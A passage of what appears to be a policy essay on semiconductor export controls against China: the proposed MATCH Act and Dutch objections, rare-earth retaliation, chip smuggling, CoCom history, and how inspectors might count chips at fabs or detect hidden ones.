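The sponsors want to close a gap between American and allied controls. American toolmakers may not service their machines in China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still may. ChinaTalk reports that Congress sees this as unfair to American companies, which accepted limits assuming that others would follow. ChinaTalk also considers the law close to permanent, since no president could lift the controls alone. The five-year limit in the House text makes that doubtful, because Congress could let the controls lapse by not acting.

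Dutch ministers objected repeatedly to the bill in November. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament on the 26th that the United States should not set export policy for Dutch companies. The government is working with Germany, France and the European Commission, and would ask Washington not to apply the law if it passed, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" ahead of a technology summit on 2 December. Both remarks appear in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with an interest in the dispute, but they match what Dutch and European officials have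 said elsewhere. When European officials complained to the White House, it replied that the bill was Congress's initiative, according to 葉 (2026) in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*.

Critics of the bill estimate that it puts up to $9 billion of ASML's Chinese sales at risk, including $1 billion to $1.5 billion from servicing, according to IO+. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the law would speed up China's development of rival machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, citing Reuters). John Moolenaar, a House sponsor of the bill who chairs the committee on China, replied in a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market anyway.

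Dassen and Moolenaar both expect China to try to replace ASML, but they disagree about whether more sales would delay that. China was developing immersion machines while it could still buy them, and it bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. So the fear of a ban already gives China a reason to replace ASML, and continued sales give it machines to use in the meantime. Threatening a ban for years without imposing one may be the worst policy for anyone who wants the leverage to last. A full ban would increase the incentive somewhat, since Chinese fabs would have to buy local machines, but it would also end the supply of ASML machines they could use while China develops its own.

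The ban would also cost American buyers money. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that abruptly ending ASML's sales and servicing would reduce output at the memory makers CXMT and YMTC and raise the price of memory for phones and servers worldwide.

By early December the bill was close to passing. Supporters had attached it, with two others on AI chips, to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose consent they needed, agreed on 3 December. Negotiators had softened the servicing clause from a flat ban to a requirement that ASML get American permission to service restricted machines. This gives the decision back to the administration, which the sponsors had wanted to bind. Then Senator Ruben Gallego said the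 bill was too broad and might slip to 2027, as IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December. Sjoerdsma was on the way to Washington to argue against it.

### Whether controls have stimulated Chinese innovation

The sales of Chinese toolmakers give Dassen's argument some support. Their share of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases more than tripled in the three years after the October 2022 controls. It is much higher in etching and deposition, where those controls hit American sellers hardest, than in lithography, where ASML could keep selling most of its DUV range. That is what one would expect if controls stimulate local industry. But etching machines are also easier to build than lithography machines, and the Chinese government, which has funded domestic tools since long before 2022, now requires fabs to buy them. Nobody can observe how fast toolmakers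 such as Naura would have grown without the controls.

Better evidence comes from a case in which China restricted exports. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, studied the period after China cut its rare earth exports in 2010. Industries outside China that relied heavily on these metals innovated more and increased their exports. They mostly learned to use less of the restricted material, which is much easier than building an EUV machine.

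American suppliers bear part of the cost of export controls. In a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Matteo Crosignani and colleagues (2024) found that suppliers whose Chinese customers came under the controls lost about $130 billion in combined market value. Many also dropped Chinese customers that the controls did not cover. Those customers then had a reason to look for Chinese suppliers.

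Controls have probably sped up China's replacement of foreign machines that it was already close to making itself. There is much less evidence that they have sped up its development of EUV. China had wanted EUV for years, and money was never the main obstacle.

### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China's strongest form of retaliation is restricting exports of metals. It produces about 98% of the world's raw gallium and more than half of its refined germanium, and it refines roughly 90% of the rare earths, a group of 17 metals, some of which are used in the strongest magnets. Silicon chips need very little of any of these. Gallium goes into radar, lasers and power electronics, germanium into optical fibre and night-vision lenses, and rare-earth magnets into cars, missiles and the moving stages of lithography machines. China's leverage therefore comes from hurting other industries until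 their governments ease the chip controls.

China has tightened its own export controls soon after moves by the United States and its allies. In July 2023, days after the Dutch published their first licensing rules for DUV machines, it announced that exports of gallium and germanium would need licences. On 3 December 2024, one day after the American controls on HBM, it banned sales of both metals to the United States. In April 2025 it responded to new tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths, and within weeks some car plants outside China had to stop production because they lacked magnets.

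The next exchange followed Farrell and Newman's pattern closely. In late September 2025 Washington extended its restrictions to companies majority-owned by firms on its blacklist. Ten days later China announced that foreign goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, and that it would review sales for advanced chipmaking case by case. This was China's version of the American rules on foreign products. Both governments suspended their measures that November.

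The Netherlands has faced the same pressure. In September 2025 its government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips with a Chinese owner. China stopped exports from Nexperia's packaging plant in Guangdong, carmakers in Europe and Japan ran short of parts worth a few cents each, and the Dutch government suspended its order after seven weeks. The MATCH Act would expose Dutch companies to more retaliation of this kind. Under Chinese decrees from April 2026, foreign companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions risk heavy penalties, so under the act ASML might be unable to obey American law without breaking Chinese law.

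China's leverage over minerals should be easier to escape than the allies' leverage over lithography. Gallium is a by-product of aluminium refining, and American industry uses only about 20 tonnes a year. A single plant planned in Western Australia is meant to produce 100 tonnes. The chemistry is old, and the main obstacle is that China can undercut any newcomer on price, so governments have begun to guarantee minimum prices. But switching suppliers still takes time. Japan started to diversify after China cut off its supply of rare earths in 2010, and a decade later it still bought about 60% of them from China, down from around 90%. China can probably use this leverage through the early 2030s, when the allies' hold on DUV machines is likely to weaken.

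### American reversals and the toolmakers' sales

Allies also watch how the United States treats its own products. In July 2025 it lifted its ban on design software as part of a deal in which China agreed to release rare earths, trading away what it had presented as a security measure. It also let Nvidia sell China the H20, and later the much stronger H200, in return for a share of the proceeds (a quarter for the H200). Dutch critics ask why ASML should give up sales to China when Nvidia is allowed to make them.

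That complaint is weaker now. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, though it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. One bill attached to the defence bill would bar sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Opinion in Congress shifted in November after a spying scandal that involved Nvidia's chief executive, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The administration was less eager for new curbs. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the same month that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", in an interview quoted in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

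ChinaTalk sees an advantage in this split. If Congress passes the law, American negotiators can tell Beijing that they cannot trade it away, just as they could with a 1974 law that denied the Soviet Union normal trade terms. This works only if Beijing believes them, and it knows that the administration would still decide how strictly to enforce the law.

Toolmakers in every allied country have a financial interest in selling to China. Moolenaar's committee found that five of them (ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) sold $38 billion of equipment there in 2024, 66% more than in 2022 and 39% of their total sales. The controls had made Chinese fabs rush to buy whatever was still legal. ASML now expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026. The companies can afford to lose more of these sales if the AI boom keeps bringing in orders from other customers,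 but they will lobby harder to keep them if it ends.

### Front companies and smuggling

Huawei's biggest success against the controls came through an order that TSMC accepted as ordinary business. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to Bitmain, a maker of bitcoin-mining machines, ordered processor dies from TSMC. In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the American government, which blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025.

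By then, Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies, enough for about 1.45 million of its 910Cs. At 0.76 H100-equivalents each, those chips have as much computing power as all the AI chips China is expected to make in 2026. If half the dies on each wafer worked, TSMC needed about 70,000 wafers to make them, or 0.5% of the wafers it ships in a year. A company with hundreds of customers could easily overlook an order of that size.

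In response, the Bureau of Industry and Security has required fabs since January 2025 to presume that an advanced processor falls under the controls unless an approved designer or packaging company vouches that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors or otherwise qualifies. This closes the route Sophgo used, but only at fabs that obey American rules.

Smugglers move finished chips in smaller amounts. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. The company now requires many cloud customers outside the United States to run software that can track its processors, and another of the pending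 bills would require some kind of tracking.

Chipmakers have also found ways around the equipment rules. American rules depend on what a plant makes and who owns it, so a company can buy machines for a plant that officially makes older chips. SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that an enclosed wafer bridge connected a restricted SMIC fab in Shanghai to a neighbouring fab that could still import tools. The MATCH Act would deal with this by restricting any plant that SMIC, Huawei or several other companies own or have ever owned.

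### CoCom, 1949 to 1994

The Western allies once maintained such controls for 44 years. In late 1949 the United States and its European partners set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. It had a small office in Paris and no treaty. Members agreed on lists of restricted goods. A member that wanted to sell a listed item had to ask for an exception, which any other member could veto.

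Unanimity did not stop CoCom members from abandoning controls. During the Korean War, CoCom adopted stricter rules for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain wanted to trade with China and asked for years to relax these rules. In 1957 it unilaterally stopped applying the extra restrictions. Most other members followed, but the United States kept its own embargo. Exceptions also weakened the controls in the 1970s, and the United States itself requested a large share of them. It began opposing exceptions for the Soviet Union after the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

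The next attempt to compel allies failed. In 1982 the Reagan administration, with little consultation, ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order within months. According to ChinaTalk, the MATCH Act is less likely to provoke such defiance, because Dutch and Japanese negotiators have discussed equipment controls for years and their countries' security does not depend on the sales. By contrast, Europe in 1982 wanted Soviet gas to reduce its dependence on Middle Eastern oil.

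The allies were slow to detect cheating in the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair. Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials that it was exporting simple milling machines to Leningrad, but from 1982 it delivered advanced ones that could shape submarine propellers, and Kongsberg supplied the computers to control them. CoCom learned of the deal only in late 1985, from a former employee of a trading company involved, and Japanese officials at first found nothing wrong. A 1988 American law shut Toshiba Machine out of the American market for three years. Japan raised its penalties and hired more inspectors. Pressure worked because Japan agreed that its company had broken a rule Japan had accepted, whereas the Netherlands has not accepted the rule in the MATCH Act.

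CoCom dissolved in March 1994, just over two years after the Soviet Union did. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, cannot veto a member's exports and includes Russia, so the allies have built their chip controls outside it.

CoCom shows that an alliance can withhold technology for decades while its members fear the same enemy. Today's allies are less united over China than CoCom's members were over the Soviet Union, and they sell far more to China than those members sold to the Soviets. Controls are also harder to sustain when they depend on several countries. If each of five essential governments had a 1% chance of abandoning the controls in any given year, and these chances were independent, there would be a 37% chance that all five were still enforcing them after 20 years. At 2% a year, the chance would be 13%. The controls could survive some exits, but a single Dutch government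 could end them by withdrawing. A Dutch exit would matter far more than a German one while ASML still controlled its suppliers.

### Counting chips at the factory

If China builds a complete chip industry, refusing to sell it chipmaking machines will no longer limit how much computing it has. Other countries could still try to learn how many chips China makes and where they go, either by agreement or by threatening to act if China refuses to disclose this.

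Arms control offers a precedent for factory inspections. From 1988, under a treaty that banned medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and checked every vehicle leaving it that was big enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Chip inspectors would have to count processors inside the fabs, because an AI processor fits in a pocket and could be carried past inspectors at the gate. China would presumably demand the same access to TSMC's and Intel's fabs.

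Fewer than 20 fabs make nearly all the world's advanced AI processors, so a few hundred inspectors could watch every fab. The buildings are hundreds of metres long, take years to build and need constant deliveries of gases and chemicals. If each wafer takes about 2,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly TSMC's average, a fab processing 20,000 wafers a month uses around 55 MW. Inspectors could count blank wafers going in and good dies coming out without seeing the process settings that companies want to keep secret.

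The wafer count would have to be very accurate. Suppose a fab processes 20,000 wafers a month, each wafer has room for 80 dies the size of the 910C's, and 30% of the dies work. If the fab hid 1% of its wafers, it would gain 4,800 working dies a month, enough for almost 29,000 910Cs a year. Those would be equivalent to about 22,000 H100s, which could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 180 days.

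Low yields make cheating easier. At a 30% yield, the fab legitimately throws away 70% of its dies, and inspectors would have to check that those dies don't work. They could test a random sample and watch the rest being crushed. A second count at the packaging plant would help, because each processor needs several HBM stacks and few companies make them. A cheater would have to falsify the records of the processor fab, the memory fab and the packaging plant so that they still agreed.

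Without an agreement, governments would have to rely on satellites, spies and threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter one another from dangerous AI projects by being ready to sabotage them, with cyberattacks at first and strikes on data centres as a last resort. Fabs are just as vulnerable, since a brief power failure can ruin thousands of wafers. But threatening to attack another nuclear power's factories could start a war, and a government would need good evidence before doing so.

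### Whether a fab could be hidden

A full-sized fab is almost impossible to hide. In 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of Huawei-linked fabs near Shenzhen while the companies were still saying little about them. A small fab would be easier to hide. Iran spent several years building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow before Western governments revealed it in 2009.

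A state that wanted to make a million secret chips like the A100 within three years, enough for a run of 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, would have to process about 2,200 wafers a month, assuming 63 dies per wafer and a 20% yield. One of ASML's best immersion machines or two Chinese ones could handle the lithography. The plant would use about 6 MW, perhaps twice that because small fabs are inefficient, and would look like any medium-sized factory. China already has an estimated 350 advanced ASML machines, so inspectors would have to notice if one or two went missing. They would also have to track etching, deposition and inspection tools, since the hidden fab would need at least one of each kind.

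Memory and electricity would be harder to conceal than the fab, so inspectors who missed the fab would still have a good chance of finding the computers. A million A100s need five million HBM stacks, more than a third of what CXMT might make in three years at its estimated 2026 rate. The finished chips would draw 400 MW, or about 680 MW with cooling and other equipment, and outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity from the cooling units on its roof. The state could spread the chips over dozens of ordinary-looking sites, but training across them would be slower.

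### How older nodes add to the work

These estimates assume that inspectors need to watch only fabs that can make 7 nm chips or better. If 14 nm chips are good enough for AI, inspectors would have to watch dozens of plants, many of which make chips for cars and routers on lines that could also make AI processors. Roughly 200 fabs worldwide process 30 cm wafers. Many of those make only memory or much older chips, but inspectors would have to visit some of them to confirm that.

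Better training methods also reduce the number of chips a cheat has to hide. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 180 days on 147,000 V100s, the 14 nm-class chips. If the computing needed to train the same system falls threefold a year, about 1,800 V100s could do it in the same time four years later. At a 50% yield, those chips come from fewer than 60 wafers, which fit into three of the boxes that carry wafers around a fab. No count of wafers is accurate enough to detect so few. By then, fab inspectors could still limit who assembles millions of chips, but they could no longer prevent anyone from training that system.
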